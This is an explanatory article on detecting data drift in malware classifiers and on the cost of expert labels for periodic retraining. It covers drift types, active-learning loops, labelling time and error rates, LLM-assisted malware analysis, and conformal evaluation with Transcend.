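# Detecting drift samples for periodic retraining, and the cost of expert labels

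## What drift is and how the labelling and retraining loop works

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as Android apps into malware and benign software, or loan applicants into good and bad risks. After release, the program stays the same while its inputs keep changing, and it tends to make more mistakes. The usual remedy is to retrain it on recent examples, but someone must label them correctly first. Where that takes a specialist, as it often does in malware analysis, labelling everything is too expensive. Operators therefore select a small share of the new inputs, often the ones that least resemble the old training data, have experts label only those, and retrain on the result.

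Much of the research on this procedure comes from computer security, where inputs change quickly because people deliberately change them. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which checks each file with many antivirus products, and then rewrite the code until none of them detects it. Legitimate software also changes with every update.

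### Three ways the data can change

A sample is a single input to a classifier. The training distribution describes how often each kind of sample x occurs in the source of the training data, and how often it carries each label y. Most classification methods assume that later samples will be drawn independently from the same distribution. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes how malware breaks this assumption. Drift is any change in this distribution over time.

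The distribution gives a probability P(x, y) to every pair of sample and label. This probability can be written as P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how common the sample is and P(y | x) is how likely each label is for that sample. It can also be written as P(y) · P(x | y), where P(y) is how common the class is and P(x | y) is how often members of the class look like x. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines types of drift by which of these terms changes.

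Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a lender that judges applicants by income while wages rise across the economy. High earners become common, so the classifier has to score many applicants of a kind that was rare in its training data, and it may be less accurate on them. This is purely covariate shift only if a given income still implies the same chance of repayment. If inflation changes what a salary is worth, P(y | x) changes too.

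Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose 200 of every 2,000 apps are malicious, and half of the malicious apps and 5% of the benign ones request permission to send text messages. Then 100 malicious and 90 benign apps make the request, so "malware" is the better guess for an app that does. If the malicious share falls by half, 50 malicious and 95 benign apps make the request, and "benign" becomes the better guess, even though the request rate within each class has not changed.

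Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different label. A new loan policy can cause it suddenly, because an applicant who qualified last month may no longer qualify. Barbero and colleagues give a malware example in which a new family (a group of related malicious programs) has measured features that match those of benign apps, so an app with features that used to indicate it was harmless may now be malicious.

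With real data, it is very hard to work out how much of the error each kind of change causes. Security researchers therefore tend to call all three concept drift, and a security paper that uses the term may mean any of them.

### New classes and changed classes

Security papers often also classify drift by whether the samples belong to a class in the training data. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines Type A drift as samples from a class that the training data did not contain, and Type B drift as samples from a known class that behave very differently from its earlier members. For example, if a classifier names the family of each malicious program, a program from a new family is Type A, and any family the classifier names will be wrong. A rewritten version of a familiar program is Type B, and the classifier can name the right family but may well miss it.

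The type of drift depends on the labels as much as on the program. For a detector that only separates malware from benign apps, a family that first appeared last week is one more form of malware, and the detector can classify it correctly. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) uses "label drift" for the arrival of new families and "covariate drift" for the evolution of old ones, which are not quite the statistical meanings given above.

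Type B alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) reports that the accuracy of five models trained on early samples of certain malware families fell by between 23.0% and 38.7% on later samples of the same families. *LFreeDA* (2025) puts the accuracy of such models on the later samples at 42%. Both figures come from earlier work on a single dataset, MalwareDrift, which covers seven families, so they provide little independent support for each other.

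### Measuring the loss

Plain accuracy hides much of the problem when one class is rare. Take a month with 5,000 apps, of which 500 are malicious, and a detector that labels 350 apps as malware and is right about 323 of them. It has wrongly accused 27 benign apps and missed 177 malicious ones. Its accuracy is still 96%. Three other measures show more:

- Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are right: 323 of 350, or 0.92.
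- Recall is the share of the malware that it finds: 323 of 500, or 0.65.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.76 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot earn a good F1 by doing well on one alone.

In the same month a detector with an F1 of 0.99 might miss five malicious apps and accuse five benign ones.

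Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) reported in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* that the F1 of a detector trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of deployment. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013, using features read from an app's files without running it. F1 was about 0.9 on apps from 2014, about 0.4 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and about 0.3 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

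Both results show performance declining after training, but the decline was slower for the models of Kamol and colleagues, which still did well a year later. Their exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because their dataset contained more malware than a real app store would, which affects F1, and their averages cover years that differ a great deal. They also found that a longer gap between training and testing did not always lead to a worse result.

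### One month of the loop

The standard response to drift is active learning, in which a selection rule chooses the samples that experts will label for retraining. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained their first classifier on 30,533 apps from 2012, about a tenth of them malicious. In 2013, roughly 4,000 new apps arrived each month. In one setting, the labelling budget (the number of samples experts can label in the period) was 200.

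During the month, the current classifier predicts a label for every app. A second calculation gives each app a drift score, which is higher the more suspect the app is. The 200 apps with the highest scores go to an analyst, who decides whether each is malware and, if so, which family it belongs to. These apps join the training set with their new labels, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set, which took Chen and colleagues about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The updated classifier then predicts labels for the next month's apps, and the cycle repeats.

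Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) give a formula for updating the training set in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. In simplified form, it is D(t+1) = D(t) ∪ S(t), where D(t) is the labelled training set at step t and S(t) is the batch of new samples that experts have just labelled. The full version also adds samples that the classifier has labelled itself. The expert-labelled batches are small compared with the starting set. At 200 labels a month, a year adds 2,400 apps to the original 30,533.

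The effect is still large. Over seven years, a classifier that Chen and colleagues never updated missed 38% of the malware on average, while the best earlier active-learning method, with 200 labels a month, missed 14%. However, the researchers used later antivirus verdicts in place of an analyst's labels, so every label arrived immediately and was treated as correct. Some detectors also decline even with monthly retraining.

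About 3,800 of the 4,000 apps never reach an expert, so if the score fails to flag some new kind of malware, nothing in the loop will correct the mistake and the next classifier will repeat it. The loop doesn't have to run monthly. Yang and colleagues propose to flag samples as they arrive, label some of them, and consider retraining once enough have accumulated. An operator can also act on a flag before any label exists by withholding the classifier's prediction and referring the sample to a person, which researchers call rejection.

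A system can flag samples by threshold or by budget. A threshold rule flags every sample with a score above a fixed value. CADE, built by Yang and colleagues, flags every sample that scores above 3.5 on a scale that compares its distance from the known classes with the usual spread inside each class. A budget rule ranks all the month's samples and sends a fixed number from the top for labelling. Chen and colleagues used budgets of 50, 100, 200 or 400 samples.

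The choice between a threshold and a fixed labelling budget matters most when drift comes in bursts. If 40 samples exceed the threshold in a calm month and 1,500 in the month of an outbreak, the threshold rule leaves analysts with almost nothing to do in the first month and several times more work than they can manage in the second. A monthly budget of 200 labels keeps their workload level, but in the calm month 160 of the labels go to samples below the threshold, and during the outbreak 1,300 suspect samples get no label.

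### What a flag is meant to find

People design drift scores to flag at least three kinds of samples, and a sample of one kind often doesn't belong to the others. Some scores are meant to flag samples unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD). Others are meant to flag samples the classifier gets wrong, or samples whose labels would most improve the next model, which researchers call informative.

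Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that unusual inputs are not always misclassified, and ordinary ones sometimes are. They brightened a set of test images so heavily that a neural network's accuracy on them fell from 94% to 38%. The network still labelled one brightened picture of a cat correctly, but it mislabelled an unaltered picture of a frog from the original test set. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject the cat and accept the frog.

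Whether an unfamiliar sample is misclassified also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues compared two encoders, which are networks that map each app to a point so that similar apps lie close together. Neither had seen the malware family admogo in training. One placed about half of the admogo apps in or near the region of benign apps. The other, which was also trained to pull different malware families loosely together, placed the admogo apps among the known malware, where a classifier can easily label them correctly.

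The opposite case, a sample that looks familiar but is misclassified, is more dangerous for the loop. In June 2014 a ransomware family called Mecor appeared in Chen and colleagues' data. Two detectors, a support vector machine (a simple, widely used classifier) and the researchers' own model, missed every Mecor app, and the family made up 47% of the malware that got through that month. The support vector machine's least certain predictions were sent to the analyst, but none of them were Mecor apps, presumably because the classifier was too confident that those apps were benign. Its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. The researchers' model used a score that also compares each app with its nearest neighbours in the training set. This score picked out some Mecor apps in June, and the model's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July.

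Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the problem lies in the scores themselves. Confidence-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is between the labels it has, and distance-based scores measure how unusual the sample's learned features are. Neither measures whether the sample comes from a different source. In their example, a classifier for cats and dogs may label a picture of an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. The argument is strongest for new classes, which the classifier had no reason to learn to recognise.

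Informative samples are the most useful for retraining, but they are the hardest to identify directly. One criterion that Minnei and colleagues tested involves retraining the classifier twice for each candidate app, once with the app labelled as malware and once as benign, and measuring each new model's average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. The two results are averaged, each weighted by the probability that the current classifier gives to that label, and the apps with the highest averages go to the expert. Done literally, this takes 8,000 retrainings for a month of 4,000 apps. Most systems instead use strangeness or uncertainty as a proxy for informativeness, assuming that the model has most to learn where it has seen least. This assumption is reasonable but can fail. For example, if 200 almost identical new apps top the ranking, the last hundred labels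 will probably teach the model very little.

Precision and recall can measure drift flags as well as predictions, but researchers must first decide what counts as a correct flag. Yang and colleagues mainly tested whether CADE flagged samples from families absent from the training data. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, instead tested whether scores picked out misclassified samples, using Android apps from 2022 to 2024. CADE's score did badly on this test. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most ordinary, 17% were misclassified, about twice the typical error rate for all apps. None of the sixteen combinations of classifier and score they compared placed more than a third of a month's errors among its 400 most suspect apps. A random choice of 400 would have caught about 12%.

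Suppose a classifier makes 280 errors in a month of 3,500 apps, and experts label 400 apps selected using a score. If the score catches 30% of the errors, the experts find 84, and the classifier was already right about the other 316 apps. Labelling those 316 does little to stop errors, but it may still improve next month's model, because correct but uncertain predictions can show where the model needs more examples.

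## What an expert label costs

How much work 400 labels a month requires depends on what the expert does for each one. Deciding whether a file is malicious may take an analyst a couple of minutes, while explaining how the file works may take a week. Papers on drift usually report the number of labels without stating which of these tasks is involved.

### A quick verdict or a full analysis

For a quick verdict, often called triage, the analyst reads two reports. One comes from VirusTotal and lists how many antivirus engines flag the file, who signed it and the names people submitted it under. The other comes from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the file and records which processes it starts, what it writes to disk and which servers it contacts. If half of the engines flag the file and it injects code into other programs, the analyst can stop there.

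In full reverse engineering, the analyst uses a disassembler or decompiler to turn the machine code into something readable, then works out what the program does, function by function. To slow this down, malware authors compress or encrypt the program (packing), scramble its logic (obfuscation), or have it stay idle until some trigger occurs. Apvrille and Nakov (2025), in *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, put the time for a full understanding at one to ten days per sample.

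Benign files are harder to label than malware, because one clearly malicious act is enough to identify malware, while no single act proves that a program is harmless. Unless the analyst finds an identical copy at a trusted source or a signature from a trusted publisher, they could rule out a hidden backdoor only by reverse engineering the whole program. In practice, analysts accept a file as benign when it looks legitimate and they find nothing wrong with it.

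The best measurement of how long a quick verdict takes comes from *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018). The study covered the 172,612 Windows programs that a large security company collected on one busy day. Automatic tools dealt with 85% of them, leaving about 26,000. Six of the company's analysts, with two to six years of experience, then labelled random samples of the remainder, spending between 30 seconds and 90 minutes on each file. At their average pace of two and a quarter minutes per file, a cursory look at 24,000 files would take 900 hours, and the whole remainder would take one person more than 100 eight-hour days.

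Files varied widely around these averages. The analysts settled over 95% of the files that resembled no others in the collection from the two reports alone. But they marked about a third of the files that did nothing in the sandbox as needing further work. Among files that did only a little, they wanted a deeper analysis for 59% of the ones they judged malicious. A quick verdict is therefore possible mainly when the sandbox has already recorded what the file does. Even then, the label may lack the malware family, which some retraining methods need. The analysts could not name the family for about half of the files that resembled no others and that they judged malicious.

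Labeling time for the loop in the previous section can therefore vary widely. At two and a quarter minutes each, the 200 apps that Chen and colleagues select in a month would take seven and a half hours. At three days each, they would take 600 working days, or nearly 30 analysts working full-time for the month. The true figure is probably closer to the low estimate, but well above it because a drift score picks out unusual apps. If a third of the 200 needed one hour each, which Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues consider a conservative guess for difficult files, those apps alone would add 67 hours.

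### Analysts' time against the volume of malware

*What do malware analysts want from academia?* (Botacin, 2024) surveyed 21 professionals in early 2023 about unpacking, deobfuscation and finding triggers. Seventeen said they lacked the time for at least one of these tasks on more than half of their samples, and thirteen said they lacked the skill. More experienced analysts were no less short of time. None had a fully automated process, and ten worked mostly by hand.

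Only three of the 21 survey respondents analysed malware full time, so labelling has to fit around an analyst's other duties. Eleven said they very often receive variants of malware they have already analysed, and labelling those probably does little to improve a classifier. The survey is small, and more than half of its respondents worked or had worked for antivirus companies, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

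Far more new files appear than experts could label. The security company Kaspersky detected over 815,000 malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. Kaspersky's *The number of Trojan banker attacks on smartphones increased by 56%* (2026) reports 255,090 new packages of banking Trojans, which steal login details for financial services, 271% more than in 2024. According to TechNadu's *Q1 2026 Android Threat Landscape*, Kaspersky found more than 306,000 malicious packages in the first three months of 2026, about 50% above the quarterly average for 2025.

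At the pace of the Windows analysts, a quick look at the 815,000 packages would take about 17 people a full year. Full analysis at three days each would take 2.4 million working days. Analysts wouldn't need to examine every package, because the count is of distinct files and many belong to known families. In the Windows collection, antivirus names alone assigned 69% of files to a family. But the count also excludes the benign apps that analysts would have to clear.

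### Treating reviewers as a scarce resource

In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues ran an early experiment on how much a limited number of expert labels is worth. They used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They trained a malware detector on the first year of data, then retrained it every week from January 2013 on and tested it on the following week's files.

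Before each retraining, the system labelled a file malicious if antivirus engines already detected it or the current model scored it very high. It sent the highest-scoring remaining files to a reviewer, up to a fixed budget, and labelled the rest benign. Without review, all the remaining files would have been labelled benign, so a review could change a label only by finding malware, and the highest-scoring files were the most likely to be malware. Because few files were reviewed, Miller and colleagues gave those the reviewer had cleared ten times the usual weight in training.

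They compared detection rates with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files:

| Reviews per day (average) | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 80 | 89% |

Each of the first ten daily reviews improved the detector by about half a percentage point, and each of the next seventy by about a sixth of a point. With 80 reviews a day, the detector performed almost as well as it would have with the correct label for every training file. At two and a quarter minutes each, 80 reviews take three hours.

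This is a very good return, but the experiment favors the reviewer in two ways. The simulated reviewer's labels came from antivirus scans done at least eight months later, whereas a human who sees a file in its first week has less evidence. The data was also only about 1% of VirusTotal's submissions, roughly 1,200 files a day, so 80 daily reviews covered about one file in fifteen. Miller and colleagues expected that a larger stream might need more reviews to get the full benefit, although an operator could also train on a subset.

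### Antivirus votes as a substitute

Most research uses no human labels. Researchers submit each file to VirusTotal, count the engines that flag it, and call it malware if the count reaches some cut-off. This costs almost nothing, and it produced the later verdicts that Chen and colleagues used in place of an analyst.

A file's label depends on the chosen cut-off. Miller and colleagues used 32 engines and labelled a file malicious if at least four flagged it. Aonzo, Han and colleagues, in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, built a training set in which malware had more than 21 detections and benign files had at most three. A file with ten detections is malware under the first rule and is excluded under the second. A stricter rule like this gives cleaner labels, but it removes many of the files on which a detector is most likely to fail.

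A low cut-off can label harmless programs as malware. Aonzo and colleagues included WinDirStat, a harmless program that shows what is filling a disk, with a report in which five engines flagged it. The four-engine rule would label it malware.

The number of engines that flag a file also changes with time. In Miller and colleagues' data, 29.6% of the files that VirusTotal scanned more than once gained at least five detections between the first and last scans, while only 0.25% lost five or more. Antivirus companies would rather miss malware at first than block a legitimate program, so their engines tend to label new files benign. Suppose two engines flag a file on its first day and nine flag it six months later. With a cut-off of four, the file is labelled benign in the first month's training data and malicious in the final evaluation. Miller and colleagues therefore waited eight months after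 data collection ended, then rescanned every file with fewer than ten detections.

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found much less change. After a year, changes in antivirus labels affected only 3.5% of their samples, and they concluded that a company can process files on the day it collects them. The two results are compatible, because a file that goes from 12 detections to 20 keeps its label, and most files collected in a day belong to families that the engines already know. The 3.5% may still matter a great deal for drift, because few engines detect a new family in its first weeks, so their vote is least reliable when the classifier most needs a label.

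Quick expert verdicts are also not fully independent of the antivirus vote. The analysts in the study of one day's files relied heavily on the number of detections, and sometimes declared a file malicious solely because more than half of the engines had detected it. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues did not consider this good practice, and attributed it to their request for a very fast decision. An operator who pays for two-minute labels may therefore get verdicts that partly repeat the antivirus count.

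### How often experts are wrong

Aonzo and colleagues tested human judgement directly by turning triage into an online game. The 110 players were 38 experts from companies and universities and 72 students. Each had up to an hour to classify the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 benign, from sandbox reports. Players opened each report one part at a time and lost points for every part they opened.

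The experts got 16.1 of the 20 right on average, in 29 minutes, while the students got 13.7 right in 44 minutes. Nobody got all 20 right. The five experts with more than ten years of experience each made two or three mistakes, and years of experience did not predict the score.

More than 60% of the experts misjudged the same three files: a virus that infects other programs, a component of a video game, and a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool that intercepts key presses much as spyware does. Taking the majority opinion of several analysts would not have corrected these errors. Having experts recheck the files they were unsure about would not have been enough to fix every error either, because about half of them made more mistakes than the number of files they said they were unsure about.

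These results are hard to reconcile with what Miller and colleagues assumed. They expected a reviewer to miss malware more often than to label a benign file malicious, since malware authors try to make their files look harmless. When they simulated a reviewer who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly labelled 5% of benign files malicious, detection fell from 89% to 82%, which still kept ten of the seventeen percentage points gained from reviews. The experts in the game missed an average of 1.7 of the 11 malicious files, or 15%, and wrongly labelled 2.3 of the nine benign ones, or 26%, about five times the simulated rate.

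I would not carry the 26% over to a working analyst, however.

The game penalised players for looking at more evidence, hid the antivirus results for 16 of the 20 files, and included some benign programs chosen because they behave suspiciously. An analyst with more time and full reports should do better. But the experts spent about a minute and a half per file, close to the pace that makes labelling many files affordable, so labelling at that speed probably loses some accuracy.

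### What AI has changed

Large language models have more clearly shortened full analysis than improved its verdict. Apvrille and Nakov tested r2ai, which connects a language model to the disassembler Radare2, on recent Linux malware. In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst with eleven years of experience at the security company G DATA tried a similar setup with GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample whose hidden files needed decrypting.

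| Task | By hand | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing Devura (Apvrille and Nakov) | 3–4 days | 2 days |
| Analysing Goldoon (Apvrille and Nakov) | 4–5 days | 2–4 days |
| Analysing RudeDevil (Apvrille and Nakov) | 5–6 days | 3–4 days |
| Writing a decryption script (G DATA) | about 6 hours | 30 minutes, plus up to an hour of checking |

The r2ai times are estimates from the researchers' own experience, with an error of up to a day either way, so the time saved on Goldoon could be zero. The model costs very little compared with the analyst's time. Apvrille and Nakov paid at most one or two dollars a day when they asked the model single questions, and seven to ten dollars when it worked through a task in many steps. G DATA puts the cost of one analysis at 5 to 20 euros with pay-per-use pricing, so 200 analyses a month would cost 1,000 to 4,000 euros.

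An expert still has to check the models' output. In one analysis the model invented two commands that the malware did not have, and Apvrille and Nakov noticed only because its answers to different questions disagreed. In another it proposed a debugging session that would have run the malware on the analyst's own computer. The G DATA analyst found frequent mistakes in the key points of reports even after five rounds of automatic verification. Scripts were much safer, because the analyst can run a decryption script and see whether it decrypts the file. The analyst considered verdicts of "benign" or "malicious", which can't be tested this way, the models' weakest output. Given access to VirusTotal, the models mostly followed the antivirus engines, as the human analysts had done.

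In a larger test for *Trident*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read 1,000 sandbox reports, half from malware. It recognised 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign files. Both rates are better than those of the experts in the game, though on different files and without a penalty for reading the whole report. The model is still not accurate enough to label files on its own. At these rates, in a month with 4,000 files, 400 of them malicious, it would correctly flag 385 and wrongly flag 317, so about 45% of its "malware" labels would be wrong.

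*Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a Microsoft agent that reverse engineers files without human help. It runs decompilers and other tools, records its evidence and gives a verdict. On a public collection of Windows drivers, it reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. Microsoft then tested it on nearly 4,000 files that none of its other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for human experts. On these files, its precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.26, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files.

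This second test more closely resembles a queue of drifting samples. Together, the three figures imply that a little over half of the files were malicious and that the agent flagged about 650 files, roughly 580 of them correctly. About half of the roughly 3,350 files it left unflagged were malware, so its "benign" verdicts were almost useless as labels. An operator could use its "malicious" verdicts as labels, with one in nine wrong, and spare analysts about a sixth of the files.

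Microsoft has since reported individual successes. In Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, the agent analysed a variant of a known backdoor function by function, without help, although the variant shared none of the family's published indicators. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, a Microsoft research manager said that the agent had several times contradicted a human expert and been right. Neither source gives a new error rate on a large set of difficult files, which an operator would need to plan a labelling budget.

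*Trident* reduces the need for new expert labels by using Gemini to write detection rules from malware that experts have already labelled. It discards any rule that matches a benign file in the training data, an automatic check that a verdict alone lacks. The full system takes a majority vote of these rules, an ordinary classifier and Gemini's own verdict. Over a year of Windows files from 2019 and 2020, it reached an average F1 of 0.982 with no new labels, against 0.978 for a classifier retrained every month on expert labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files.

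The files in that comparison were public years before Gemini's training ended, so the model may have been trained on them. To check, the researchers had a newer Gemini version write rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026, then tested the rules on 589 others from the same year. The rules caught 93.9%, about the same as before, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The test does not show how well the rules detect later malware, because the training and test samples came from the same period. The researchers also had no benign files from 2026, so the rules' false positive rate on current legitimate software is unknown.

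## Flagging samples by the classifier's confidence and by conformal p-values

The drift score that takes the least extra computation is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. Most classifiers already compute it, so an operator can send the least confident predictions to an expert without training another model.

### The classifier's own confidence

A neural network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. For K classes with logits z(1) to z(K), the probability of class i is

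p(i) = e^z(i) ÷ (e^z(1) + … + e^z(K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes to detect both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. The lower this probability is, the more suspect the sample. According to *VOLTA* (2026), this method is still the most widely used baseline.

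The weakness of softmax is that it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network is trained on three malware families, and an ordinary member of the first gets logits of 12, 5 and 4. Its softmax probability for that family is 0.999. A program from a fourth, unknown family shares a few traits with the first and gets logits of 6, 1 and 0. The evidence for the first family is much weaker, but the probability is still 403.4 ÷ (403.4 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.99. Logits of 1, −4 and −5 would also give 0.99. The network has no output for "none of these", so a sample that fits two families very badly gets a high probability for the third.

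Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence on the noise was 91%. Confidence was still useful for ranking, because in a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence 90% of the time. An operator who trusted every prediction above 0.9 would therefore accept much of the noise, but could find a good deal of it by reviewing the samples with the lowest confidence.

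The ranking was much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a network that had learned grammar from newspaper text, the same pairwise figure was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. Random guessing gives 50%. A lightly rewritten version of known malware is probably closer to the weblog case than to the noise, because it still resembles the training data.

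Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute a score directly from the logits. It is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. In the example above, the score is 12.0 for the ordinary program and 6.0 for the unfamiliar one, so it keeps the difference that softmax removes. In a real case they report, a network's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a picture of the kind it had trained on and 0.99 for a picture from an unrelated collection, while the new scores were 11.19 and 7.11. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, softmax confidence also accepted, on average, 51% of images from unrelated collections, and the new score accepted 33%.

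The gain is smaller on harder data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares many scores on five image collections, with an average pairwise figure of 81.6% for softmax confidence and 84.0% for the energy score. On SSB-Hard, whose images closely resemble the training classes, both figures were 72.1%. *VOLTA* also notes that many scores that beat softmax confidence at finding unfamiliar inputs are worse at finding misclassified ordinary ones, so an operator who wants to find both kinds of input may gain little by switching.

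A support vector machine (SVM) has no softmax, but a sample's distance from the decision boundary, called the margin, serves the same purpose. Drebin, an Android malware detector used in many drift studies, describes each app by features such as permissions and web addresses. Each feature has a weight, and the sum of the weights determines which side of the boundary the app falls on. Apps near the boundary are suspect. But a feature that never occurred in training has no weight, so an app with three familiar benign features and forty new ones gets the same margin as an app with only those three. A large margin therefore shows only that the features known from training favor one class. Softmax can give an unfamiliar sample a score of 0.99 for the same reason.

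### From a score to a p-value

A confidence of 0.6 is also hard to interpret by itself, because it is unusually low for a malware family whose members usually get 0.99 but normal for one whose members usually get 0.65. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) therefore compare each new sample's score with the scores of earlier samples from the same class. They call this conformal evaluation, after conformal prediction, the branch of statistics it comes from.

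The procedure starts from a nonconformity measure, a function that gives a higher score the less a sample resembles a class. Almost any classifier can supply one. For an SVM, it can be the margin with its sign reversed, so apps near the boundary get the highest scores. For a random forest, it can be the share of decision trees that vote for another class.

The next ingredient is a calibration set: samples with known labels that the classifier did not train on. Take a forest of 100 trees, with 100 malicious and 100 benign calibration apps. A new app arrives, and 62 trees vote "malware" and 38 "benign", so the forest labels it malware. Its nonconformity to the malware class is 0.38. Suppose only 2 of the 100 malicious calibration apps score 0.38 or more. The app's p-value for malware is the share of calibration apps that are at least as strange:

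p = (number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) ÷ (number of calibration scores) = 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02

A sample's credibility is the p-value for the class the classifier chose. Its confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other classes. The new app's nonconformity with the benign class is 0.62. If 1 of the 100 benign calibration apps scores at least that high, the p-value for benign is 0.01 and the confidence is 0.99.

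This app has low credibility and high confidence, which means it fits neither "malware" nor "benign" well. From the forest's 62 to 38 vote alone, the app would seem to lie somewhere between the two classes. The two class probabilities must add up to one, so they can't both be close to zero, but both p-values can. An app with high credibility and low confidence would look ordinary in either class.

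Finally, Transcend rejects the prediction if its credibility is below the threshold for the predicted class. Each class has its own threshold because some classes are much more varied than others. A simple choice of threshold is the first quartile of the p-values of correctly classified calibration samples. Transcend and its successor instead search for the thresholds that give the best results on the calibration data.

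Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, tested the idea by training a decision-tree classifier on seven of the eight Windows malware families in a public collection and giving it samples of the eighth, Tracur. The classifier labelled 358 of them Vundo, 140 Kelihos_ver1 and 11 as one of two other families. Some of the probabilities behind those labels were above 0.5, but the p-values for all seven families were close to zero. The nonconformity measure was the classifier's probability with the sign reversed, so the p-values used no new information about the Tracur samples. They were close to zero because true members of the seven families had received much higher probabilities.

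### What the p-value guarantees

Suppose that nothing has changed, and that new malware comes from the same source as the 100 malicious calibration apps. The new app and the calibration apps are then exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 101 is equally likely. With a threshold of 0.02, Transcend rejects the app only if fewer than two calibration apps are at least as strange, which means it must be the strangest or second strangest of the 101. The chance of that is 2 in 101, or about 2%. (The app in the example, at exactly 0.02, just passes.)

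A threshold of 0.02 rejects about 2% of the ordinary samples of a class. In a stable month with 4,000 apps, this would be about 80 false alarms, or 40% of a labelling budget of 200. The 2% rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 100 calibration apps, the true rate for a given set could easily be 1% or 4%.

Small classes cause a further problem. If a family has 20 calibration samples, its p-values can only be multiples of 0.05, and a sample falls below 0.02 only if it is stranger than all 20. That happens to about one in 21 ordinary samples, or 5%, instead of 2%. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies conformal evaluation to network intrusion detection, adds one to the top and bottom of the p-value's fraction, as if the new sample were part of the calibration set. This turns 2 ÷ 100 into 3 ÷ 101. For the family of 20, the lowest possible p-value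 becomes 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, so a threshold of 0.02 would never reject any sample.

The conformal guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms, not the share of drifting samples that go unflagged. It holds for any nonconformity measure, even one that assigns random numbers.

Drift removes the guarantee because new samples are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the rejection rate can move in either direction. If malware authors change their apps so that half of them score beyond nearly all the calibration apps, the 0.02 threshold rejects that half. If the changed apps instead look like typical benign software, the classifier labels them benign with a credibility of perhaps 0.5 or 0.6, and the threshold rejects almost none.

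For a chosen error rate ε, conformal prediction outputs every label with a p-value above ε, and the true label is among them with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This guarantee requires exchangeability and a sample that belongs to one of the known classes, and drift can violate both assumptions. Conformal evaluation leaves the prediction to the classifier and treats low credibility as evidence that one of the assumptions has failed. Barbero and colleagues compared conformal evaluation with CP-Reject, which predicts by conformal prediction and rejects uncertain predictions. On Android apps that changed over several years, the F1 of CP-Reject was about the same on the apps it accepted and the apps it rejected, so its rejections were not useful. It worked considerably better on PDF files from a five-week period, which changed much less.

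### The first test of Transcend

The main Android test in Jordaney's thesis used an SVM trained on the Drebin collection of 123,435 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. He tested it on 4,500 benign and 4,500 malicious apps from another collection, Marvin, which runs to 2014. When no predictions were rejected, the classifier detected 1,610 of the malicious apps, a recall of 0.36, and misclassified two benign ones as malicious.

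Transcend used thresholds on credibility to reject 2,627 predictions. Of these, 2,386 (about 91%) were malicious apps that the classifier had labelled benign, and the other 241 were benign apps it had labelled correctly. Recall on the remaining apps rose to 0.76, although the classifier still labelled 504 malicious apps as benign.

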